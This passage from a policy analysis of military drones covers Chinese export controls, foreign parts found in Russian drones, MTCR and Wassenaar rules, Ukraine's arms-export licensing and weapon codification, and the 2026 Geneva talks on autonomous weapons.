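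The United States experienced a smaller version of the August 2026 measure in October 2024, when China stopped battery sales to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over its sales to Taiwan. Korean and Japanese cells were on the market, but substitutes can take half a year to arrive, and Skydio rationed batteries until the following spring.

The new measure covers many more firms but is milder, because exporters can still apply to send listed drones and parts to the United States, though officials will review each case strictly. On the day of the announcement, McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, predicted slower deliveries rather than immediate shortages, with small manufacturers suffering most. Testing that forecast will require separating the effects of China's review from those of America's own restrictions on foreign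 drones.

China's November 2026 export rules are unusual because they could hurt Russia. They took effect on the 18th and cover some of the engines in the Shahed-type drones that Russia builds at Alabuga, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China and said Kyiv had given it the names of the Chinese manufacturers, but added that some critical parts were still not covered. Vivdych's *Licensed, not banned* (2026) notes that exporters may still sell the engines with a licence.

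### What inspectors found in Russian drones

The United States, Europe and their allies used sanctions to try to keep Russia from getting chips that dealers all over the world keep in stock, whereas China mostly restricted parts that its own factories make. Wrecks show how well the sanctions worked, because many of the parts in them carry a brand and a date.

Conflict Armament Research examined 20 Shahed-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written for the research institute IISS. The inspectors could identify the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of those were foreign. One drone recovered in April 2023 contained a part that a Chinese company had made that January. Within about three months, the part had gone into a drone in Iran and reached Ukraine.

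Sanctions did not keep foreign electronics out of later designs either. Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign electronic parts in a new version of the jet-powered Geran-5, which Russia began using in early autumn 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Without a total, this count doesn't show what share of the electronics was foreign. The drone also carried a Russian-made copy of a foreign anti-jamming antenna, so Russia is replacing some imports.

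Replacement has gone further in missiles. Inspectors dated 466 parts from a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024. The Russian share rose from 29% of the parts made in 2021 to 90% of those made in 2023. This would be expected if sanctions had cut off new foreign parts and Russian firms had replaced them. However, more than half of all the parts were still foreign, and most of these were older, so the factory may have been using up its stock. The figures also come from only one missile. Russia builds far fewer missiles than drones and can more easily afford expensive domestic parts for missiles.

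Sanctions changed the route by which most electronics reach Russia. A Russian maker of satellite-navigation units stopped buying in Europe immediately after the invasion and bought more from China. The Moscow Times cites a Bloomberg report that Russia now gets nearly 90% of its restricted technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier. FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) states that China produces nearly 80% of the electronics in Russian drones. A third of the parts that inspectors documented in Russian missiles and drones bore American brands. These figures are compatible because a chip can have an American brand, be made in an Asian factory and reach Russia through a dealer in Hong Kong, so the country it is assigned to depends on whether the count is by brand, factory or dealer.

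The dealers may be a better place to intervene than the factories. Conflict Armament Research followed hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers, and many led to the same few large distributors. The trade is therefore concentrated enough to be a chokepoint, but small dealers may be too easy to replace. A buyer who loses one can set up another, and a new company in Hong Kong does not even need an office there. Pressure on the large distributors to check their customers would be harder to avoid.

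There is no good evidence for the popular story that Russia, under sanctions, took chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators for its weapons. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in 2022 that it was doing this, and CSIS repeats a version of the claim, but Hayes found nothing that directly supports it. Inspectors did find ordinary commercial chips, but Russia could buy those new.

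### What to compare output with

If the restrictions were meant to stop mass production, they failed. Ukraine built about five times as many drones in 2025 as in 2023, and Russia's recorded drone output in April 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier.

Snake Island Institute and CSIS instead argue that the restrictions raised costs, pushed buyers towards middlemen and gave China power over both armies. Rising output is consistent with this view, because an industry that grew fivefold might have grown sevenfold with free access to parts. The proper comparison is with what makers would have built without the restrictions.

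Nobody can observe that number, and the usual proxies for it are poor. *Building the Arsenal* gives output of up to 200,000 FPVs a month, a need for 400,000 uncrewed machines a month, and capacity of 10 million drones a year, or about 830,000 a month. On these figures, output is at most half of the need and about a quarter of capacity. CSIS attributes part of the gap between output and capacity to China's controls. But the capacity figures are manufacturers' own estimates, and a factory without orders would stand idle even if China shipped every part it needed.

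A better measure would be the number of drones, among those ordered and paid for, that arrived late because a restricted part was missing. Researchers could then compare restricted parts with similar unrestricted ones, before and after the same date. If delays grew for thermal cameras but not for propellers after September 2024, the controls would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare the price of a motor in Shenzhen with its price in Kyiv, because a general shortage would raise both, while an export control would mainly widen the difference. For Russia, the best available comparison is between actual and planned production. Alabuga met its Geran contract a year early, which suggests that sanctions did not keep production of that drone below what Russia had planned.

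On present evidence, the second reading is right about sourcing and partly right about cost. Its most important claim is about China's leverage, but output statistics cannot test that claim because the leverage depends on a restriction that China could impose and has not. Yakovenko of TAF gave ABC News a rough idea of the leverage's size, estimating that using only Western parts might make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by roughly the same percentage. With a fixed budget, a 60% price rise alone would reduce purchases by 37.5% (1 − 1/1.6). The rest of his estimated fall would have to come from Western suppliers being unable to deliver enough parts.

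Ukraine's partners have in effect accepted this dependence for now. Kyiv reportedly obtained a European Union exemption to buy Chinese drone parts, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026).

China's power as a supplier is limited. Parts already reach buyers through third countries, so a ban on sales to Ukraine alone would work poorly, and a ban strict enough to stop this trade would lose China customers everywhere. Russia has reduced its dependence on China by moving some motor production home. Over several years, new magnet plants and sensor factories elsewhere would make both sides less dependent on China, but their owners will need buyers willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

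The engine licences of November 2026 may be the clearest test so far of whether China can slow production of a Russian weapon. A Shahed-type engine is bigger and has fewer civilian uses than an FPV motor, so customs officers have a better chance of recognising it. If Alabuga's output of more than 5,500 Gerans a month falls in 2027 while Russia's other drone plants keep growing, China will have shown that it can. If output does not fall, Russia may have a stock of engines, China may be granting the licences, or the engines may again be crossing the border declared as cooling units.

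## Export controls on drones, software and know-how

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending something abroad. China's licences for drone engines are one example. A government can attach the requirement to:

- a finished item, such as an armed drone
- a technical threshold, such as a range of 300 kilometres, whatever the machine is for
- an end user, such as an army under an arms embargo, even if the item is on no list
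- an intangible transfer, such as code sent by email or a training course

An exporter checks whether the item is on a control list and, if it is, applies for a licence that names the buyer and the purpose. Officials can refuse, or ask the buyer's government for an end-user certificate, a written promise not to pass the item on without permission. The system relies on exporters to come forward, because customs officers open few parcels and don't see what is sent by email.

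### Missile rules applied to drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and was designed for missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement of 35 countries that apply a common list of controlled items through their own laws. The list also covers drones, armed or unarmed.

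Category I of the list includes drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments are supposed to refuse almost all exports of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use goods within the US Commerce Department, calls this a "strong presumption of denial" in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Category II includes drones with the same range that carry less, and governments judge these case by case.

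The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the one-way distance a drone can fly on a full tank at its most efficient speed, ignoring the limits of its radio link, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls by fitting a weak transmitter.

The regime covers drones that cannot reach 300 kilometres only if they can fly autonomously or out of the operator's sight and have a sprayer holding more than 20 litres. These drones are included because they could spread chemical or biological agents, so the missile list can cover a large crop-sprayer but not an FPV drone built to kill.

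The United States has twice loosened its reading of these rules. In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Since September 2025 the State Department has reviewed exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft, the National Law Review reports. The 2025 change made it easier to sell more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters (2025).

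The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that American restraint had let China and Turkey take over the market. That is plausible for the largest drones, but Turkey's TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so an American drone of the same size would never have faced the presumption of denial. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change modest and recommends more radical reform. Neither change affects cheap drones, because none carries 500 kilograms.

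### The Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include Russia and Ukraine but not China, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). It has a munitions list of 22 categories of items designed for military use and a separate dual-use list. Members update both lists every year, but each country writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

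The European Union combines the Wassenaar and MTCR entries in one dual-use list that binds every member state, but each state licenses arms exports itself. The list can lag behind its sources. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) came out in mid-November 2025 and incorporated the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Three weeks later, Wassenaar's members announced further changes, including new wording on imaging sensors and cameras. By comparison, a drone like Britain's Octopus goes through about eight versions a year.

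EU states can also require a licence for items that are not on a control list, for example when the exporter learns that they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes the national rules, including a Flemish decree of December 2025 that also covers technical assistance.

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of most weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods. In January 2026 Commerce eased its rules for commercial drones that can stay in the air for less than an hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* justifies the change on the grounds that such drones are already widely available abroad.

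### Four test cases

| Item | MTCR | Munitions list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed hobby FPV | no | no | usually no |
| The same drone, armed | no | yes | not needed |
| FP-1 long-range drone | Category II | yes | not needed |
| Trained model or autonomy module | only if made for a listed drone | if designed for a weapon | usually no |

The Wassenaar dual-use list covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, or for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. Most FPVs run out of battery in less than half an hour, so an unarmed hobby model needs no export licence unless the buyer raises concerns or the drone carries a listed part, such as a good thermal camera.

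An unarmed drone can still be a military item. The munitions list covers drones "specially designed or modified for military use", in Global Affairs Canada's wording for its national version. An FPV that a Ukrainian factory designed for attack is therefore a military item even if it ships without its explosive charge.

Fitting a hobby drone with a weapon modifies it for military use and puts it on the munitions list, even if it cost $400 and every other part came from a shop. But a buyer can avoid this control by importing the drone unarmed and arming it at home, as the Islamic State did.

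Fire Point's FP-1 drone flies about 1,600 kilometres with a payload of up to 120 kilograms. That is more than five times the Category I range threshold but less than a quarter of the payload threshold, so the FP-1 belongs in Category II. Officials also have to consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload by replacing fuel with explosive. If the fuel for the 1,300 kilometres beyond the threshold weighed as much as the whole payload, replacing it would give a payload of 240 kilograms, less than half of what Category I requires.

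*Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook chapter on the regime, says the list includes systems with lighter payloads because chemical and biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, have no substantial minimum weight. The FP-1 is also a weapon, so exporting it would require an arms licence anyway.

An engineer who emails a trained recognition model to a drone maker in another country may need an export licence, depending on what the model is for. Under EU law, sending controlled software electronically is an export. The UK government counts software, technology, documents and diagrams as dual-use items if they have both civil and military uses. A model trained to find tanks for an attack drone is software designed for a weapon, which is a category on the munitions list. A public model for ordinary photographs is generally not on any control list.

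Whether a trained model counts as "software" is less clear. The MTCR defines software as programs, or sequences of instructions, whereas a trained model is mostly a large table of numbers that a program reads. But the MTCR's definition of technical data includes models, algorithms and tables, so a trained model could still count as controlled "technology". Either way, the MTCR covers the model only if it serves a listed item. For example, the MTCR could cover terrain-matching data made for the FP-1 but would not cover the same kind of data made for an FPV.

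The regime also exempts software that anyone may pass on freely, including open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot. Permission to export a listed drone covers the minimum software needed to run it and later bug fixes, but not the source code or updates that improve performance. Under such a rule, sending a partner an improved version every six weeks would require new permission each time, unless the original licence covered future versions.

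The computer in an autonomy module may be an ordinary board from a shop, but software designed for attack can make the whole module a military item.

### Ukraine's unwritten ban

Ukraine never banned arms exports by law. As Matviienko (2026) explains in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*, a commission under the National Security and Defense Council had to approve them, and the commission either did not meet or rejected every application. Until February 2026, almost nothing left the country except parts for weapons that Ukraine had delivered earlier.

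On 19 September 2025 President Zelensky announced a "controlled export" of some weapons to help pay for drones at the front. The commission met in February 2026 for the first time in more than eight months, and the first wartime licences followed, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian arms producers receive first wartime export licences, Kyiv says* (2026). In April, Matviienko found that the government was still approving only joint production, not direct sales of finished weapons.

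The first publicly known permit for finished combat drones was issued by early July. Vlasti.net reported that it covered a batch of F10 strike drones for the American armed forces, under a contract for 2,000. Vlasti.net is a weak source, but the National Security and Defense Council confirmed in October that companies in the same Pentagon programme, Drone Dominance, had received permits.

On 1 July the government also created a fast track, Resolution 875, which cut the review from up to 90 days to 30. Most applications no longer go to the commission, and if a ministry or security service misses its deadline, officials treat its silence as consent. A summary by AMV Law Offices, published by Chambers, and Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* set out the main conditions:

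1. The defence ministry has codified the product, meaning that it has formally approved it for supply to the armed forces.
2. The maker has state defence contracts or is on the register of firms that compete for them.
3. The contract is worth at least 15 million hryvnias, about €300,000, unless it is for parts.
4. The buyer's country has signed a "Drone Deal" with Ukraine. Nine had done so by 8 July, including Saudi Arabia, Denmark and Estonia but not the United States or Britain.
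5. The buyer's government promises that nobody will re-export the product without Kyiv's permission.

A government receiving Ukrainian technology must also promise to tell Ukraine about any improvements to it. Training has no separate category yet, and officials treat it as part of the sale of goods.

The two law firms differ on whether weapons that Ukraine considers critical to its defence can be exported. Chambers says in one passage that such exports are prohibited, while Sayenko Kharenko says they go through an extra review by the commission. The council's announcement, *В Україні запроваджено Fast Track для експорту окремих категорій військової продукції*, supports Sayenko Kharenko.

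Ukraine's fast track for arms exports had produced no permits after three months, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). Officials had not finished the lists of critical products and eligible countries, so firms did not know what they could sell or where, Laichter (2026) reports in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*.

The older, slower route worked, despite a pause of just over a month in the summer when the council changed its leadership. Between February and 5 October the commission handled more than 400 applications and approved over 90%, according to the council. Five days later Ukrinform reported that 18 companies had permission to sell finished weapons. The approval rate overstates how open exports are, because most early applications concerned repairs, parts and warranties. Finished weapons account for only about one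 approval in 20, and firms that expected a refusal may not have applied.

### Why makers want exports and the army worries

Makers say they can build far more than Ukraine can buy. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026) cites a defence ministry estimate that the industry could produce $50 billion of weapons in 2026, against state purchases of at most $13 billion. Capacity figures are generous, but exaggeration alone cannot explain so large a gap. Foreign buyers also pay more. In June a Ukrainian unit contracted to buy SL-10 FPV drones for about $513 each, Laichter reports, while the Pentagon's programme set a price of $4,500 for a drone with similar key specifications.

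The army's supporters reply that any weapon sold abroad is one fewer for a soldier in a trench. They also fear that donors will ask why Ukraine needs aid if it has arms to sell, and that the technology will reach Russia through a careless buyer. Interceptors are an especially difficult case because the Gulf states want them for the same reason Kyiv does. In late March Russia attacked Ukraine with nearly 1,000 drones in 24 hours, and Matviienko doubts that Ukraine has interceptors to spare.

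Both sides could be right about different products. If the army would not have paid to use a manufacturer's spare capacity, using it for exports does not deprive the army of drones, and the export income could finance more production. But exports can delay Ukrainian orders if exporters and army suppliers compete for the same scarce thermal cameras or engineers.

Resolution 875 has a sensible test for telling these cases apart. If the defence ministry blocks an export because the army needs the product, it must sign a contract to buy it within 30 days. Otherwise the maker can apply again, and the ministry cannot raise the same objection again. This prevents officials from holding back drones they have no money to buy, but it could also force them to release drones that soldiers need.

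The fee is a bigger problem for many firms. The state charges 20% of the value of finished weapons and technology and 30% of the value of parts, and makers pay before they know whether they will get a permit. Under the 25% profit cap, a drone that costs $400 to build sells to the state for at most $500. If the maker exported it at that price, the 20% fee would take the entire $100 profit. At the Pentagon's price, the fee would be $900, but the maker would still have about $3,200 in profit before the costs of transport and meeting American rules.

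Parts makers have less room to absorb the fee. Anastasiia Mishkina of the industry association Tech Force in UA gave Laichter the example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to produce and competes with a Chinese one at $150. A 30% fee on a $150 sale leaves the maker $105, a loss of $15. At 20%, it would break even. The fee makes it harder for Ukrainian firms to compete with Chinese parts abroad.

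The licensing system also favours established companies. To export independently, a maker needs a cabinet decision, which takes six months or more. It can instead use one of six state exporters, which take a share of the contract, or join Defence City, a scheme with tax benefits whose financial checks exclude many start-ups. OSW warns that political selection of exporters could concentrate the market in firms close to the authorities.

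### Do hundreds of makers defeat export controls?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The parts are commercial, so governments cannot restrict them without hurting civilian trade.
2. There are too many makers for governments to watch.
3. Knowledge crosses borders without any shipment.

Therefore, the argument concludes, export controls on drones fail.

The first premise is mostly true of FPVs, but an armed drone still needs a licence, however ordinary its motors are. The licence requirement matters to an army that wants 10,000 identical drones with training, spare parts and updates, because it will normally buy them openly from a company that wants to stay in business. It matters much less to a cartel or rebel group that needs 50, because the group can avoid the controls by assembling the drones itself from commercial parts.

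Officials have to watch fewer makers than the second premise implies, because a workshop that only supplies a nearby brigade exports nothing. Makers that want large foreign contracts need documents, payments and shipments, and most have applied for export permission. The Ukrainian state is also their main customer. OSW reports that Zelensky has warned firms that made interceptors abroad "behind the state's back" that they could lose their state contracts.

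That threat is weaker against firms the army cannot do without. OSW notes that some companies that moved production to Central Europe after 2022 supply the drones Ukraine uses for strikes deep inside Russia. Strict controls also encourage other firms to leave. In an October 2025 survey, 51% of makers were considering moving production abroad. Of those, 61% cited export restrictions as a reason and 89% cited security. SkyFall reportedly worked with a British company to enter the Pentagon's competition, possibly to get around Ukraine's restrictions, and General Cherry agreed to have its drones built in the United States.

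However, a company that moves abroad still faces export controls. A Ukrainian firm that builds drones in Poland needs Polish permission to export them, and one in Texas needs American permission. Kyiv loses influence over where the drones go and the host government gains it, which is a serious loss for Ukraine if the host would allow sales to countries that Kyiv would refuse.

The third premise is the hardest to answer. Export law covers files and training, but nobody inspects encrypted messages at a border, and officials will usually learn of an illegal transfer only after someone uses what was sent. The law can deter a company that could lose contracts, but it can do little about an engineer who has memorised a method or about software that anyone can get for free.

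Even an export control that eventually fails can delay a buyer, and the delay matters more when the technology becomes obsolete quickly. If a control delays a buyer by *d* months and the product stays useful for *L* months, the buyer loses a share *d*/*L* of its useful life. A three-month delay removes half the useful life of an FPV radio design that jammers will defeat in six months, but only 5% for a long-range drone that will still be able to reach the same power stations in five years.

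Delay can also do harm, because it affects only exporters who apply for a licence. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian defence firms, told Matviienko that 90 days was "an eternity" in a market where opportunities can close within weeks. Unless a control also slows smuggling and theft, it mainly leaves lawful buyers with older technology.

The argument from decentralisation therefore holds for commercial parts, unarmed hobby drones, free software and general piloting skill. It holds partly for autonomy modules and trained models, because a government can stop a company from selling them openly and withhold updates, but cannot reliably stop someone from passing on a single copy. It is weakest for long-range drones and large orders of armed FPVs, because these involve identifiable sellers, bulky shipments and continuing support.

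The spread of long-range drones has depended more on governments' willingness to supply them than on the number of makers. Russia obtained the Shahed because Iran's government wanted to supply it, and monitoring private workshops would not have stopped that. Ukraine's unwritten export ban kept finished weapons in the country for nearly four years, even as the number of drone makers grew into the hundreds.

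## Safety standards and human control

Officials who grant an export licence decide who may receive a drone. Whether the drone works as promised, and whether a person chooses what it hits, are different questions that people often lump together as "safety". The word covers at least four properties of an armed drone:

- User safety: the machine does not harm the soldiers who carry, arm and launch it.
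- Reliability: the software does what its maker says it does.
- Lawfulness: an army can use the weapon without breaking the laws of war.
- Human control: a person keeps meaningful control over attacks.

A drone may be safe to handle, work as its maker promised and leave the choice of target to a person, or it may do only some of these. An FPV drone that explodes while a soldier is connecting its battery is dangerous to its users, even though a pilot would have chosen its target. A drone that searches a square kilometre and destroys any lorry it finds may be safe to handle and work exactly as promised, but no person chose the lorry, which may be civilian.

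### What codification tests

Codification is the formal approval that lets Ukraine's armed forces buy and use a weapon model. A guide for makers, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples*, describes the procedure as it stood in January 2026:

1. The maker builds the product, writes its design documentation, specifications and operating manual, and draws up a test programme.
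2. The maker runs the tests, or applies to use a military range.
3. The maker sends the ministry five documents: a description with performance figures, the test programme, a report confirming each declared figure, draft specifications, and a statement that the design documentation exists.
4. Officials check the papers. A military representative examines the design documentation and approves the specifications.
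5. A temporary commission compares the test results with the declared figures and makes a recommendation.
6. The ministry gives the model a NATO stock code.

The NATO code is a catalogue number and does not mean that NATO has tested the drone. The whole review takes ten days if the papers are in order, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. The papers often contain faults, and the ministry's *Only five documents* lists the most common ones, including makers declaring figures they have not tested.

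The commission checks the drone against the maker's own description. For example, if a maker declares a range of 10 kilometres and a lock on moving vehicles at 500 metres, the test report has to confirm both. But the drone can pass without anyone measuring how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank if the maker declares nothing about false locks.

On 2 March 2026 the government greatly reduced the state's role in this procedure, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026). Makers now approve their own specifications and the ministry only registers them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The ministry also no longer has to confirm that it needs a product before approving it. Drones and tactical jammers can be bought on the maker's own quality certificate, with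 no further state inspection. On 25 November the government simplified approval again, Ukrinform reported. Under that decision, jammers are to enter service within ten days of their tests, according to UNN.

Ukraine has stricter procedures for some defence products than codification, which leaves more of the testing to the maker. Under the state testing institute's *Certification Schemes for Defense Products*, a certification body decides how to choose the samples, and some schemes include a review of production.

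| Property | Useful evidence | Place in codification |
|---|---|---|
| User safety | handling trials, accident records | operating manual, and any safety figures the maker declares |
| Reliability | tests in jamming, smoke and snow | tests of the figures the maker declares |
| Lawfulness | a legal review of the weapon and its intended use | none of the five documents |
| Human control | mission settings, rules for operators | none of the five documents |

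### A thousand approvals in half a year

The ministry approved 1,000 weapon models of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 892 of them made in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). That is about 5.5 a day. The total may have been slightly higher, because the ministry had reached 1,000 by mid-June. It had approved 659 by the same point in 2025, according to *1,000 pieces of military equipment, including more than 300 UAVs* (2026).

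Aerial drones made up 413 of the half-year total. By 22 September the count had reached 650, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026), so the pace of approvals rose from 2.3 a day in the first half of the year to about 2.8 over the summer. The 650 include 238 strike copters, 231 drones with fibre-optic control and 42 interceptors. Because these categories describe the airframe, the job or the control link, they do not show how many of the approved drones can select their own targets.

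Many of the models are probably variants of drones the ministry already knew. A new variant takes less time to check than a new missile, so a high count does not prove that reviewers were careless.

There is much less evidence about defects than about approvals. The ministry's announcements omit the numbers of applications it refused, models it withdrew and soldiers hurt in handling accidents. Reports of unfit FPVs do not establish a defect rate, and neither do failed strikes, since jamming and armour cause most of those. The ministry could learn more by comparing complaints per thousand drones before and after the March reform, using the reports that units already send to makers through the state marketplace.

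### A new version every four weeks

Even a thorough test covers only the version of a drone that was tested. Under the January guide, a maker that improves the performance of an approved model, or changes its operating conditions, must put it through what the ministry calls type tests. A military representative agrees the test programme and picks the samples, and a commission appointed by the maker carries out the tests. If a change does not affect performance, the maker only has to file a notice for the representative to approve. The guide does not mention software updates.

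The procedure is better at catching improvements than new errors. Suppose a maker retrains its drone's recognition software for winter. If the drone can now lock on at 800 metres instead of 500, a declared figure has improved and the maker should run type tests. But if the range stays the same and the software starts mistaking snow-covered tractors for guns, the maker could argue that a notice is enough because no declared figure has changed.

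The number of software versions is a bigger problem. If 500 makers each change their software every four weeks, they produce 6,500 versions a year. That is 26 per working day, and more than three times as many as the weapon models the ministry would approve in a year at its 2026 pace.

The work also depends on how much testing each version needs. If a drone attacks the wrong object with probability *p*, the chance that it makes no such error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 300 trials, so a tester needs about 300 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the drone attacks the wrong object less than 1% of the time. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

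| Who is tested | Versions a year | Test flights a year, at 300 per version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 makers | 6,500 | 1,950,000 |
| 150 makers | 1,950 | 585,000 |
| 10 makers of autonomy modules | 130 | 39,000 |

The top row is not feasible, since it would take almost two million flights. However, the figure of 500 drone makers comes from generous official counts, and the number actually working is closer to 150. The figure of ten module makers is an assumption, but their 39,000 flights would average about 156 per working day, which a few ranges could handle.

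Recorded footage would reduce the work of testing much further, because a computer can run new software on 300 filmed approaches without a flight. Such a test would find many recognition errors, but it would not show how the drone handles wind or vibration, or what happens when its own steering changes the camera's view. A sensible scheme would test every version on footage and only some in the air.

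### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the treaty. It does not prescribe a method for this review or require a state to publish its findings, so Ukraine's lawyers may be reviewing drones separately from codification.

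An ordinary FPV drone raises few legal questions, because its explosive charge is conventional and the pilot sees the target and can apply the law much as a gunner would. If software selects the target, lawyers have to assess whether it can tell soldiers from civilians where the army plans to use it. They might reasonably approve the drone for a stretch of front that civilians have left but forbid it over a town, where false alarms can outnumber correct alerts. The unit's orders would then need to include that limit, and preferably the drone's mission settings would too.

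It can also be unclear when a software update turns a drone into a new weapon. Lawyers would hardly need to review code that saves battery power. They should review the drone again if an update lets it choose a target itself instead of waiting for its pilot, even if the maker delivers the change as one of 13 routine updates that year.

### American, Ukrainian and European rules

The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapons requires more than Ukraine's codification guide does. Designers must build a weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. A commander might exercise that judgement before launch by limiting where, when and against what the drone may act. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike.

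Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Testers must use realistic conditions and consider how an enemy would respond. When the software changes, they repeat tests to check that important safety features still work. In an emergency, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review by senior officials, but not the legal review.

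A drone whose pilot chooses the target does not need the senior review, but it generally would if a software update allowed it to select targets itself. The directive therefore handles updates much better than the Ukrainian guide, at least on paper. The revision now under way could change these requirements.

Ukraine's stated policy is that software recommends and an operator decides, which mostly describes current practice in Delta. The law did not define autonomy in 2025, and Ukraine has since begun testing drones that select their own targets. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR. Without a rule requiring a person to stay in charge, the next minister can drop the practice, even if current officials sincerely support it.

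NATO's standards are more developed for aircraft than for targeting software. STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing drones heavier than 150 kilograms, chiefly to protect people on the ground from crashes. It doesn't cover FPV attack drones, which weigh a few kilograms and are designed to fly into their targets. NATO also adopted principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but its members have to develop their own tests for these principles.

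The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its safety requirements do not apply to a purpose-built attack drone. The European Defence Fund may not finance the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people, but this restriction does not affect firms that use other funding.

### How the Geneva talks ended

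The main attempt to write international rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that it had met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible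 treaty.

According to In den Bosch, the report contains:

- a description of a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that the laws of war apply
- a requirement of human judgement and control, with some detail on how people exercise it
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

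An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target". Under that wording, an uninstalled autonomy module would probably not be a weapon, but a drone would become one when someone fitted it with the module and an explosive charge. The duty to assess the assembled weapon would fall on whoever put the parts together, which in Ukraine may be a brigade workshop.

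According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained at a meeting early in 2026 that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, which are qualities a software test would measure. After the final session, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

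In a working paper for the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a petrol station becomes a military target only through its use or location. The proposal would allow drones that attack tanks or Shaheds but prohibit drones that attack infantry. It would also prohibit the kind of attack that Ukrainian investigators believe took place in Zaporizhzhia. These limits are easier to test than "meaningful control" because an inspector with access to the software could check which kinds of object the weapon can attack.

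Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. Austria replied, in effect, that discussions had gone on long enough, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus, and China wanted one that every party could accept.

At the week-long review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The attempt failed just before five in the morning on 21 November.

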